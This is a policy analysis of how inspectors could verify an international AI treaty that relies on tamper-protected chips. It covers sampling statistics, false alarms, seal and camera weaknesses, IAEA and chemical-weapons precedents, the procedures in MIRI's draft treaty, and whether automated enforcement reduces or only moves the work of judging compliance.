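Once chips carry protection, inspectors have to check that nobody has removed it, though they can't expect to catch every case. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who said a verifier should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Mittelsteadt, who was writing about military systems rather than data centres, adds that weaker checks can still discourage a cheat who isn't sure of getting away with it.

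How many altered chips count as significant depends on the cheat's goal. The forbidden training run in the earlier examples needs 50,000, while smuggling out a finished model might need only one. Random checks are very good at detecting the training run but nearly useless for detecting the smuggling.

### Testing devices at the factory

Aarne and Petrie propose that testers take about one finished device in 1,000. They would check its behaviour, trigger the self-disabling mechanism to see that it works, and compare detailed images of the chip with the agreed design. If a saboteur has compromised n devices, and testers pick each device with probability p, the chance that they pick at least one compromised device is:

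1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 1,000 compromised devices and p = 0.001, the chance of picking at least one is 63 per cent. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote mislabels the formula as the chance of picking none.) The chance is over 99 per cent with 5,000 compromised devices and under 10 per cent with 100. If the tests miss half of the compromised devices inspected, the chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 falls from 63 to 39 per cent.

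Aarne and Petrie would also give each customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody could buy up a compromised batch. If 1,000 devices in a million were bad, a state that bought 100,000 would get only about 100 bad ones. But these checks would miss anything that happens after the devices leave the factory. They would also miss a weakness in the agreed design, because every device would match that design.

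### Sampling chips at a data centre

Inspectors would later visit data centres at random, pick chips from the registry, and check that the registered owner still has them and that nobody has tampered with them. Scher and Thiergart would use unique identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present. The table below shows how many chips inspectors need to sample at a site with 100,000 chips for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one altered chip. As long as the sample is a small part of the site, its size is roughly three divided by the share of chips that have been altered.

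| Altered chips at the site | Chips to examine |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 299 |
| 100 | 2,951 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

A cheater gains little by spreading altered chips across many sites, as long as inspectors sample from the whole registry. If 50,000 out of 10 million chips are altered, a random sample of about 600 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

Inspectors may still arrive too late to meet Nitze's standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, says it carried out more than 3,000 field checks at more than 1,300 locations in 2024. If it spread them evenly, each location would get a visit about every five months. At that pace, a state could start and finish the 58-day training run between two visits, and inspectors would find the altered chips only after the model had been trained.

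Inspections also miss chips that aren't in the registry, and a firmware exploit may leave no visible mark on the casing. An owner who gets notice of a visit may have time to swap altered chips for intact ones.

### Why the count alone can't settle the matter

Some intact chips will look altered, perhaps because a technician scratched the casing or a sensor failed. Nobody knows how often this would happen with a flexHEG enclosure, since nobody has built one for field use. If it happened to 0.1 per cent of intact chips, inspectors who sampled 2,951 chips at a site with no altered chips would wrongly flag about three. At a site with 100 altered chips, they would flag about six in a sample of the same size, and about three of those would really be altered, assuming that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine.

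These are averages, and by chance some honest sites would give more indications than some cheating ones. If inspectors flagged every site with six or more indications, they would wrongly flag about 8 per cent of honest sites and miss 46 per cent of the sites with 100 altered chips. Raising the threshold to eight would cut false alarms to about 1 per cent of honest sites, but inspectors would miss 76 per cent of the sites with altered chips. The share of flagged sites that are guilty also depends on how common cheating is. If one site in twenty has 100 altered chips, only about a quarter of the sites flagged at the threshold of six would be guilty.

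A larger sample reduces the effect of chance. If inspectors examined all 100,000 chips, they would find about 100 indications at the honest site and 200 at the other, a gap far too wide to be chance. But an honest site where 0.2 per cent of intact chips look altered would also give 200. Rough handling during shipping or a poor production batch might double the rate, so inspectors would need to know each site's normal rate before they could interpret its count.

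Large violations are easier to distinguish from false indications. With 1,000 altered chips at the site, the sample of 299 contains on average three altered chips and produces 0.3 false indications. With only ten altered chips, the sample of 25,900 contains on average 2.6 altered chips and produces about 26 false indications.

Inspectors can learn much more by examining the suspicious chips forensically than by counting them. Baker and colleagues describe methods the chip industry already uses to investigate failures, in which a laboratory strips a chip layer by layer and scans each layer with a powerful microscope. Suppose a laboratory clears 99 per cent of the intact chips it receives and correctly identifies 90 per cent of the altered ones. It would then report at least one altered chip from the 2,951-chip sample at 93 per cent of the sites with 100 altered chips, and at only 3 per cent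 of honest sites.

Those accuracy figures are assumptions, and the inspection is slow and destroys the chip. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping many copies of a chip at once, each down to a different layer. This would work for a flaw that a factory built into a whole batch, but not for a single chip that someone altered after delivery. They still list checking a scanned chip against its claimed design as a research problem. A laboratory might also miss an attack that copied a chip's secret key without leaving a physical trace.

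A case can stay open for years even when the forensic evidence is good. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran that it visited in 2019 and 2020. In 2025 it was still seeking explanations for how the particles got there.

### Dead, replaced and silent chips

Aarne and Petrie propose that each device record when it turns on and off, and that its owner explain any gaps at inspection. This would make it harder to secretly power down a chip and tamper with it. The record would not show an attack on a running chip, and an attacker who controlled the device might be able to falsify the record. The larger difficulty is that chips in big clusters often stop working for innocent reasons.

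*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), one of the newest measurements, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, or one for every 1,600 days of a chip's operation. With so few events, the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower. The Meta training run described earlier had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, or about one per 2,100 chip-days. At these rates, a site with 100,000 chips would have 47 to 61 failures a day, or one every 24 to 30 minutes.

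Most of these failures interrupt the work without breaking a chip, and some are network failures, which can make a healthy chip fall silent. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first network failure within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. That lifespan implies that about 1.7 per cent of links fail each month, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Alibaba measured 0.057 per cent, about 30 times lower. The number of silent chips that should alarm inspectors could therefore differ widely between sites.

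Figures for hardware faults also vary. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and many of the faults needed repair by the vendor. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says the developers of that small language model cut their daily failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, or about 3 per cent a month. If such rates apply to individual chips, a site with 100,000 chips would have 2,000 to 5,000 faulty ones a month. The BlueLM developers also found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so repeated absences aren't necessarily suspicious. Inspectors also can't assume that last year's figures apply to this year's chips, because *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent on the H100 as on the older A100.

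Even with this many innocent failures, power records could greatly reduce the number of chips inspectors need to examine. Suppose 3,000 chips at the site went offline for repair during a month, and 100 of them had been altered. Inspectors who sampled only from those 3,000 would need to examine about 88 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one, instead of 2,951 if they sampled from the whole site. At the same false-indication rate of 0.1 per cent per chip, they would get a false indication only once in about 12 visits, though chips fresh from repair may look altered more often.

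Inspectors could also examine dead chips. In an earlier example, a state destroyed about 5,600 chips while unlocking 50,000. It might try to hide these among thousands of hardware faults a month, but an ordinary fault doesn't trigger the self-destruct mechanism. If one chip in 1,000 self-destructs by accident each year, as assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 100 such cases a year, so 5,600 would stand out. Aarne and Petrie propose that a trusted facility destroy failed devices. Its staff could count how many had self-destructed, though they would miss any chips that the owner claimed to have lost.

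Routine monitoring data might help explain why a particular chip failed. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) presents Falcon, a system designed to warn of GPU faults before staff open a repair ticket. An inspector could look for similar signs of decline in a failed chip's records. Finding none would prove little, because some chips may fail without warning and the owner may control the records.

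### How well have seals and cameras worked?

Researchers have found that most seals are easy to defeat, meaning that someone can get past them without leaving signs an inspector would notice. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, a team defeated every seal it examined. This took between three seconds and two hours per seal, with an average of four minutes. More expensive seals were not reliably better. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) extended the assessment to 198 more seals. The problem extends beyond shops and warehouses. Argonne National Laboratory's *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessments* (2012) reports that the laboratory's team had assessed well over 1,000 security and nuclear safeguards devices, systems and programmes.

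At four minutes a seal, ten people could get past 50,000 seals in about eight working weeks, though they would have to do it unseen. The seals tested at Los Alamos had uses including theft prevention, drug tests and consumer products, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an enclosure with its own sensors. *It's in the way that you use it*, an article in the trade magazine DC Velocity, reports that the testers list as a myth the idea that seals have no security value because all of them can be defeated.

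Cameras are meant to make that difficult. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras that film the chips without revealing what they compute. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the entrances, for which there is a precedent in the START nuclear treaty of 1991. Inspectors could also visit a data centre during construction to check that it has no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues say this is established practice at nuclear sites.

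Baker and colleagues treat cameras only as a supplement to stronger checks. A camera can't detect a firmware exploit or a chip altered before delivery. With around 50 failures a day at a large site, the footage might also show many technicians removing and replacing parts. Someone would have to check that each chip returned from repair was the one that had left and that nobody had altered it while it was away.

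There seem to be no published failure rates for the IAEA's own seals and cameras. The agency's experience in Iran shows how much they depend on the state's consent, since even a working camera is useless if inspectors can't collect the recordings. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* describes the agency putting cameras back under a deal with Iran's atomic energy organisation. In September 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that June had led to a complete suspension of inspections. By November, the agency had resumed inspections at many of the undamaged sites but had not restored full inspection.

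### Monitoring the network

The network taps described in the previous section could detect an altered chip from the work it does. At 100 gigabytes a second, a typical speed for connections between servers, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. It would therefore have to analyse the data immediately or keep only a sample, which might miss a small forbidden job. Encryption would also hide the content unless the owner shared the keys.

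Taps between servers miss the data that chips inside the same server send each other. Taps on individual chips would capture more, but engineers would have to modify some of the fastest and most proprietary connections in the industry. Researchers also have not yet solved how to tell from the recorded data whether a cluster ran only its declared programs.

Suspicious readings from power meters and other external sensors can have innocent explanations, just as dead chips can. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared jobs that run slower than they should, since the owner might be using part of the cluster for something else. But *MCCL* describes "gray failures", in which a faulty part keeps working at reduced speed, sometimes through thousands of training steps. A cluster with such faults would also look too slow, even if its owner were honest.

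### Whistleblowers and national intelligence

Tampering with thousands of chips takes people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 18 per cent with 10 people, 64 per cent with 50 and almost 100 per cent with 300. In practice a state would choose loyal people and watch them, so the chances could be much lower. AI systems that take over engineering work would also reduce the number of people who need to know.

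Potential whistleblowers need a safe way to talk, because the state may be monitoring their computers. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building secured by the verifier, all for the same length of time so that a whistleblower doesn't stand out. There, employees could compare their employer's declarations with what they know, and even someone unaware of any violation might notice a false figure. Because rewards could attract invented accusations, Baker and colleagues would pay only for independently confirmed claims.

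National intelligence agencies don't need the suspected state's cooperation. Aarne and Petrie expect them to watch for sudden changes in AI researchers' behaviour, unexplained new buildings and possible front companies. There is good precedent for relying on them, since Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Weaker countries might have to rely on the agencies of stronger ones. Scher and Thiergart say that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and a state could build underground.

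Several imperfect checks can work well together if inspectors require the right number of alarms before acting. Suppose five independent checks each detect half of all violations in a year and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest sites. If inspectors act on any alarm, they catch 97 per cent of violations but also flag 23 per cent of honest sites. If they wait for at least two alarms, they still catch 81 per cent of violations and flag only about 2 per cent of honest sites.

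However, the checks would not be fully independent. An owner who bribed one repair crew could both defeat the seals and falsify the repair records, and a faulty cooling system at an honest site could disable chips and slow the cluster. A state that barred inspectors would end sampling, camera checks and staff interviews, leaving other governments to rely mainly on intelligence.

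## Who decides that a sign of tampering is a breach?

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre with 100,000 protected chips and find a two-millimetre hole in one enclosure, close to a sensor wire. The chip inside still works and still sends its "all OK" signal. The government says a technician drilled too deep while fitting a coolant pipe. Everyone agrees that the hole is there, but somebody still has to answer five questions before the other parties can act on it:

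1. What happened? A slip with a drill and a careful attack can leave similar holes.
2. Who did it? It might have been the technician, the company that owns the chip, a government laboratory, a thief after a model, or a foreign agent trying to get the state into trouble.
3. Is the state responsible for what that person did?
4. Does it matter? One chip adds almost nothing to a forbidden training run, but it could be practice for an attack on the others, or enough to smuggle out a model.
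5. What response is due? It could be anything from a repair bill to sanctions.

A laboratory can help with the first question, but even there two governments can agree on all the evidence and still reach different conclusions. Suppose both accept that such a hole is 30 times as likely at a cheating site as at an honest one. A government that had thought 1 per cent of its rival's sites were cheating should now put the probability for this site at 23 per cent. A government that had started at 20 per cent should now put it at 88 per cent. Inspectors can't settle which starting figure is right by examining the enclosure, because each government's figure depends on how far it already trusts the other.

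### Is the state responsible?

Baker and colleagues suggest using duties to report to work out who is to blame. A cloud company should notice misuse of its own chips before a foreign inspector does, and a government should notice violations on its territory. Reporting a violation points to the party reported, while failing to report one points to the company or government that had the duty to do so. In the example, a government that reported the hole on the day of the repair would look much better than one that mentioned the repair only after inspectors found the damage. But failing to report is weak evidence if the damage was hard to see, and a government that had already learned what it wanted from the chip could report its own technician to shift the blame.

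International law has general rules on when a state is responsible for an act such as tampering. The articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 hold a state responsible for what its officials do, even against orders, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its control. If a company tampers with chips for its own profit, these rules don't make the state responsible for the tampering, although the state may have broken a separate duty to stop it.

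An AI treaty could create such a duty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. Each state would promise not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. The other parties then wouldn't need to prove that a government ordered a forbidden run, though they might still argue about whether it had "permitted" a run it failed to notice.

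*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a simpler rule for diverted chips, under which the latest holder on record is responsible. Each company in the supply chain then has a reason to check its buyers. Nobody has to investigate who diverted the chip, but the latest holder may be a shell company that has since disappeared, as in the smuggling route through Malaysia.

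### From a question to a penalty

Most research on verification doesn't cover how someone would decide that a breach has occurred. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study. Baker and colleagues don't examine which organisation should do the verifying, but they do list five ways a verifier could respond to ambiguous evidence, each more costly and confrontational than the last.

The verifier would first ask for clarification. In the example, it would ask who did the repair and request the work order. Baker and colleagues cite arms control studies that recommend a permanent commission of experts for these questions, so that the parties can deal promptly with misunderstandings and technical violations. The United States and the Soviet Union set up such a commission in 1972.

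If the answer isn't convincing, the verifier could open a focused investigation of the suspicious site, with more samples, interviews and analysts. Suppose inspectors examined all 400 chips that the same repair crew had serviced that month. The government's story would be plausible if they found one more stray hole, but very hard to believe if they found 30 over the same sensor. The IAEA sometimes responds to doubtful results at a nuclear plant by having the whole inventory established again, which it calls time-consuming and costly. The expense gives owners a reason to keep good records.

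The verifier could then ask for more intrusive checks than the treaty normally allows. An ordinary compliance test would ideally reveal only a yes or a no. The owner might instead agree to release a few kilobytes of data, though that could be enough to leak an algorithm. People could also start reading the owner's confidential declarations. The owner's employees would read them first, and in the extreme case the verifier would inspect the owner's code.

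In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price Baker and colleagues use elsewhere in their study, a 30-day pause at the example site would cost $144 million. The pause would stop any violation on those chips, but not on hidden ones.

The last option is a partial penalty, or a full one that the enforcing states apply only some of the time. This is meant to deter a state from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. Imagine ten incidents at ten sites, each 40 per cent likely to be deliberate. A body that acts only when it is 90 per cent sure would act on none of them. Yet if the incidents are unrelated, the chance that all ten are innocent is only 0.6 per cent. Imposing 40 per cent of the normal penalty each time would penalise this strategy heavily. But it would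 also punish honest states for accidents, and a government would find it hard to accept a penalty for something it probably didn't do.

Baker and colleagues don't specify how much evidence should trigger each step, so somebody has to decide each time whether the last answer was good enough.

### How nuclear inspectors' reports become findings

The IAEA has decades of experience in turning inspectors' evidence into formal findings. Article XII.C of its statute sets out the route:

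1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the agency's Director General.
2. The Director General sends the report to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states.
3. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to correct it immediately.
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state doesn't correct it within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance.

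The Board can make a finding by a simple majority of the members voting, and abstentions don't count. The agency has few penalties of its own, so sanctions are up to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

The inspectors supply most of the facts, but governments decide whether the facts amount to non-compliance, which the statute doesn't define. Three cases of undeclared nuclear activity show how much room this gives them:

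| Case | What the state had not declared or explained | How the Board decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, November 2004 | Small uranium enrichment and plutonium experiments | Summary by the chair, without a vote | "Serious concern", but no finding |
| Iran, September 2005 | Nearly two decades of nuclear work, including enrichment | 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions | Finding of non-compliance |
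| Iran, June 2025 | Nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites | 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions | Finding of non-compliance |

In 2004, South Korea disclosed that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, and that others had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said it had not known about the laser experiments. The Director General still treated the failure to report the experiments as a matter of serious concern. But the Board took no further action, because the quantities were far too small for a weapon, the agency saw no sign that the work had continued, and South Korea was cooperating with the inspectors.

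South Korea and Iran had both failed to declare nuclear work that they had a duty to declare, but the Board called only Iran non-compliant. Iran's programme was much larger, and the agency said Iran had concealed it. Scale and cooperation are good reasons to treat the two countries differently, but they bear mainly on whether a violation matters and what response is due, rather than on whether it occurred. South Korea was also an American ally and Iran an adversary, and outsiders can't tell how much that affected the Board's decision.

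The Board can also make a finding without seeking punishment. In March 2004 it found Libya non-compliant, but it praised the country for giving up its weapons programme and reported the case to the Security Council for information only.

The Director General had described Iran's main failures by November 2003, but European governments were negotiating with Iran, and the Board did not make its finding until 22 months later, in 2005. A state could finish the 58-day training run from the earlier examples eleven times in that period.

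The 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared sites. The Board didn't need to prove where the material had gone or what Iran intended to do with it. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The timing doesn't show that the vote caused the attack, but governments on a similar board for AI would know that military force might follow a finding.

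The IAEA's standard inspection agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, has a clause that an AI treaty could copy. It lets the agency's Board report a state if the Board finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material. A state therefore can't escape a report simply by withholding the evidence. The Board still decides when doubts are serious enough to invoke the clause.

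### The chemical weapons inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it easy to start an inspection. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. An accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and it might have to reveal how it came to suspect the site. Governments have also had other ways to raise concerns, including private consultations. The voting rule leaves the Council little discretion over whether an inspection goes ahead, but a government still has to decide to ask for one.

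### Making tampering itself a breach

A treaty could avoid many of these arguments by making a tampered enclosure, an unexplained missing chip or a refused inspection a breach in itself, whatever the motive. Baker and colleagues mention two versions of this for states that refuse to cooperate. The verifier could presume that a refusal hides a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make the refusal a procedural violation. A state might rebut the presumption by showing that it had nothing to hide, but this would not excuse a procedural violation.

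Anti-doping rules in sport already work this way. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, a banned substance in an athlete's sample is a violation even if the athlete took it by accident. Evading a test is also a violation, and so is missing tests or failing to report one's whereabouts a total of three times within a year. Intent mainly affects the length of the ban, and an athlete who proves they weren't at fault can avoid a ban.

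The rule's main advantage for an AI treaty is speed. Inspectors can photograph a hole within minutes, while proving that someone used the chip for forbidden training could take months. Owners could still blame a technician to seek a lighter penalty, but not as a complete defence, which would encourage them to train their technicians. The rule also fits general international law, under which a state can break an obligation without intending to, unless the obligation itself requires intent.

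Scher and colleagues use several rules of this kind in their draft treaty:

- If anyone develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation, the parties assume that the aim was to create superintelligence.
- A broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction, so a state can't shrink its declared stock just by saying that some chips burned.
- If the technical body can't get enough assurance about what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off.

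The last rule is particularly useful because it applies before anyone has established a violation. The chips stay off while the parties argue, so the suspected state has a reason to settle quickly.

The harm to honest parties depends on how often inspectors raise false alarms. At the rates assumed in the previous section, an honest site with 100,000 chips would produce about three false signs of tampering per visit. If each sign counted as a breach, inspectors would find a breach on 95 per cent of visits to honest sites. Laboratory examination would reduce this to about 3 per cent, but with 100 honest sites each visited twice a year, there would still be about six false findings a year.

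The treaty would need to allow for some missing chips, because large owners will sometimes lose a few. Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of this problem, because chips can be counted but nobody can measure exactly how much plutonium is in a large processing plant. Suppose the treaty covered 20 million chips and tolerated the loss of one in 10,000 each year. A state that used up the whole allowance by itself would get 2,000 chips a year. It would need 25 years to collect 50,000, but within months it could have plenty for its engineers to practise on.

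A strict rule could also encourage honest owners to hide accidents. A technician who drills a hole by mistake may quietly fill it in, knowing that it puts the country in breach. The treaty would therefore need to be lenient with owners who report damage promptly, much as South Korea benefited from coming forward. Someone would then have to judge whether an owner reported the damage out of honesty or because inspectors were about to arrive.

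Sabotage is another danger. If any damaged enclosure counts as a breach, a rival's agent could put a state in breach by drilling into one. The treaty would have to excuse damage by outsiders, but then a state that had tampered with its own chips would blame outsiders.

Even the simple words in the rule need interpreting. Inspectors have to distinguish tampering from wear. A missing chip is "unexplained" only if someone has rejected the owner's explanation. If staff keep inspectors waiting six hours because of a coolant leak, someone has to decide whether that counts as refusing access. International law also excuses a state when an event beyond its control, which could include an earthquake or a war, makes compliance impossible. Under the strict rule, motive doesn't affect whether there was a breach, but the parties would still consider it when choosing the penalty.

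Small automatic consequences would make such a rule easier to accept. The owner of a tampered chip could lose the chip, pay for the laboratory work and accept extra inspections at that site for a year, without anyone accusing the government of cheating. Six mistakes a year would then be tolerable. The bill wouldn't deter a state planning to free 50,000 chips from their controls, but the extra inspections would make its plan harder to hide. Heavier penalties would still require someone to decide what the state had intended.

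### Who would decide under the AI proposals?

AI treaty proposals have borrowed heavily from the nuclear and chemical treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on both for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, whose inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that comply with the agency's standards, and could reassess a state that came back into compliance.

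This arrangement would settle the main penalty in advance, but a finding of breach could then cut off a whole country's chip supply, so members might hesitate to make one over a single drilled enclosure. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, probably without China, so its members would mostly be judging friendly countries. The threat would also be weaker against a country that makes its own advanced chips.

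MIRI's draft of November 2025 has a much more detailed procedure, though MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as only one example of such an agreement. In the case of the drilled enclosure, it would work like this:

1. A state that is worried about the hole notifies the suspected state, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council, which governs the treaty.
2. The suspected state acknowledges the message within 36 hours and provides an explanation within five days.
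3. If this doesn't resolve the matter, the worried state can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection. If the Council approves one, the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours.
4. The Council decides whether the state has violated the treaty. If so, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

These deadlines are short enough to interrupt a 58-day training run if the Council acts. But the Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and it could approve an inspection or make a finding only if both agreed. The articles on the Council and on disputes don't require an accused member to stand aside, so China could block both the inspection and the finding if the hole were in a Chinese data centre, and the United States could do the same for one of its own.

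The two powers might also disagree about other countries. In the IAEA's vote on Iran in June 2025, the United States supported the finding and China opposed it. The finding passed with 19 of 35 votes, but under MIRI's rule the same disagreement would have prevented it. The draft's challenge inspections would also be easier to block than those under the chemical weapons treaty, on which Scher and colleagues modelled them. Under that treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, but under the draft it goes ahead only if everyone on the Council agrees.

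A veto has the opposite effect when an activity needs permission, because either side can then block the activity. Under the draft, medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, can't start until inspectors from both the United States and China have approved them in writing. An AI treaty could use this approach more widely by requiring joint approval before a chip with a damaged enclosure goes back into service. The other side could then keep the chip out of use without needing the owner to agree to a finding. A hostile inspector could abuse this power by refusing to approve honest repairs. The draft's rule on switching off chips that nobody can verify is weaker in this respect, because it depends on an assessment by the technical body, whose decisions either Council member can veto.

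Scher and colleagues seem to expect the two powers to rely largely on their own judgement. The technical body would have to give both powers all its information, unfiltered, and each would run its own verification programme. If a state had "credible evidence" that another was working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty, it could take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware, without waiting for the Council. The draft calls these actions a last resort and says they must be necessary and proportionate. Outside emergencies, states would have to try measures such as sanctions first.

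One drilled enclosure would be very poor grounds for an air strike, but the state that felt threatened would decide whether its evidence was credible. The Council would review the action afterwards and could find it unnecessary or excessive. That finding would also need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either country could veto a finding against its own strike.

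## Does automation reduce the work of judging compliance, or move it?

If hardware enforced a treaty automatically, inspectors would not have to review training runs, and governments would argue about missing chips and enclosures that have been drilled into instead of about the runs. Whether automation saves work depends on how many disputes of each kind arise and how hard they are to settle.

### Chips that nobody has to watch

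Aarne and Petrie think a mature ruleset agreement, enforced by the chips themselves, might make it acceptable for most AI computing to go "largely untracked and uninspected".

The best argument for this view concerns owners who would never cooperate with inspectors, such as smugglers or a government that lets some of its own chips go missing. If the chips enforce the rules, investigators have much less need to find them or work out who holds them.

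Automation could also allow checks in places that inspectors can't reach. Aarne and Petrie imagine a military data centre that has no outside connection and releases only short, verifiable statements that it has complied. Few governments would let a foreign official read the code there, so without automation such a site might not be checked at all.

Some vague aims can also become rules that a chip can apply. For example, everyone may agree that developers should supervise powerful models but disagree about what good supervision is. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring developers to use a certain amount of computing power to supervise each model they deploy, and letting them choose the method. If the amount were 5 per cent, a developer running a model on 1,000 chips would have to use the equivalent of 50 chips for supervision. No official would have to judge the quality of that supervision,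 but the developer could meet the rule even if the supervision were useless.

### The same work in other places

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into four tasks: checking that owners did the work they declared, that this work followed the rules, that nobody used the declared clusters for anything else, and that no undeclared clusters exist. They discuss "compliance-locked" chips, which refuse forbidden work, as a way to deal with undeclared clusters.

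Even for that task, they consider the locks "only partly redundant" with other methods. Someone first has to find the factories that make AI chips, and perhaps the older clusters, to make sure the chips have locks. This search would probably rely on satellite images and other non-technical methods, much as it would under a treaty without locks.

The locks also create work at the factory. Aarne and Petrie's plan for overseeing production includes:

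- cameras and a resident representative of each major bloc at every facility
- background checks on staff, to look for links to intelligence agencies
- independent tests of every guarantee processor, with random assignment of chips to test sites
- manufacturing machines that might make only the agreed design until the international body authorises another
- regular attempts by invited groups, including intelligence agencies, to sabotage the process, with rewards for success

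A treaty that relied on people to review training runs would need little of this.

US export controls are an example of the work moving. In October 2023 the United States revised its definition of the AI chips it restricts. According to Aarne and Petrie, the new definition appears to have covered the right chips, and widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. Officials had less reason to worry about chips designed to fall just outside the rule and more about where the covered chips had gone.

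Moving the work can still make cheating harder. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will choose that part. Suppose the verifier would detect 80 per cent of false declarations, 70 per cent of secret work on declared clusters and 40 per cent of hidden clusters. A cheat would build a hidden cluster. If locks raised the figure for hidden clusters to 95 per cent, the cheat would switch to secret work on a declared cluster, and the chance of getting caught would rise from 40 to 70 per cent.

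### Fewer cases, but harder ones

A third view is that automation would settle most ordinary cases and leave the difficult ones to people. This fits the mixed treaty described earlier, which combines blocked training with shared test results.

A chip can't take over the difficult cases because it would need a program that could tell, from technical information alone, whether any computation was dangerous. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is entirely feasible, partly because the rules would cover technology that its own developers don't yet fully understand. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model used fewer than a certain number of operations, or scored below a certain level on a test, doesn't show that it is safe. People still have to choose these limits and revise them.

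Automation can reduce the number of cases much more than it reduces the political difficulty of judging compliance. Suppose it cut reviews from 2,000 a year to 50, all of them about the most advanced models in the United States and China. The two governments would still face nearly all the disputes most likely to end the treaty.

### Which questions go, stay and appear

The table compares the main questions under a treaty that caps training compute and calls for safety tests. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has implemented such a treaty.

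| Question | With automation | How often it arises | Technical difficulty | Intrusiveness | Political weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this declared run stay under the cap? | Disappears on working protected chips | Every large run | Moderate | High if people read code or data | High for leading models |
| Is this model safe enough to release? | Remains | Every powerful model | Very high | High | Very high |
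| Does anyone have hidden or unprotected chips? | Remains | Constantly | High | High | Very high |
| Did someone alter this device? | New | Possibly hundreds of thousands of times a year | Usually low, sometimes very high | Moderate | Low for one chip, high for thousands |
| Did the factory build the devices correctly? | New | Every production batch | High | High for chip makers | High |
| Should the parties sign this update? | New | About four times a year | High | Moderate | Very high |
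| Did the chip wrongly block permitted work? | New | Unknown | Moderate | Moderate | Depends on the owner |

A developer can usually continue a training run while it disputes an inspector's mistake. But if a chip counts the same work twice and stops the run at half the cap, the developer loses time immediately. It will want someone to check the count, and may have to show an official some of the records that automation was supposed to keep private.

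Automation sometimes replaces many judgments with a few that have wider effects. Signing four updates a year is less work than reviewing thousands of training runs, but each signature affects every protected chip in the world. A government might accept losing an argument over one training run, but it would have much more reason to fight over an update that changed the rules for all its data centres.

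### How many cases would be left?

Whether automation reduces the work or moves it depends heavily on routine checks. Suppose that officials would have to review 2,000 large training runs a year without automation. Suppose also that with automation, the treaty covers 10 million protected chips, and 5 per cent of them produce an unexplained event each year, such as a loss of contact or a sensor alarm. That would be 500,000 events a year.

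| Share of events that routine checks close | Cases left for people | Compared with 2,000 run reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5,000 | Two and a half times as many |
| 99.6% | 2,000 | The same |
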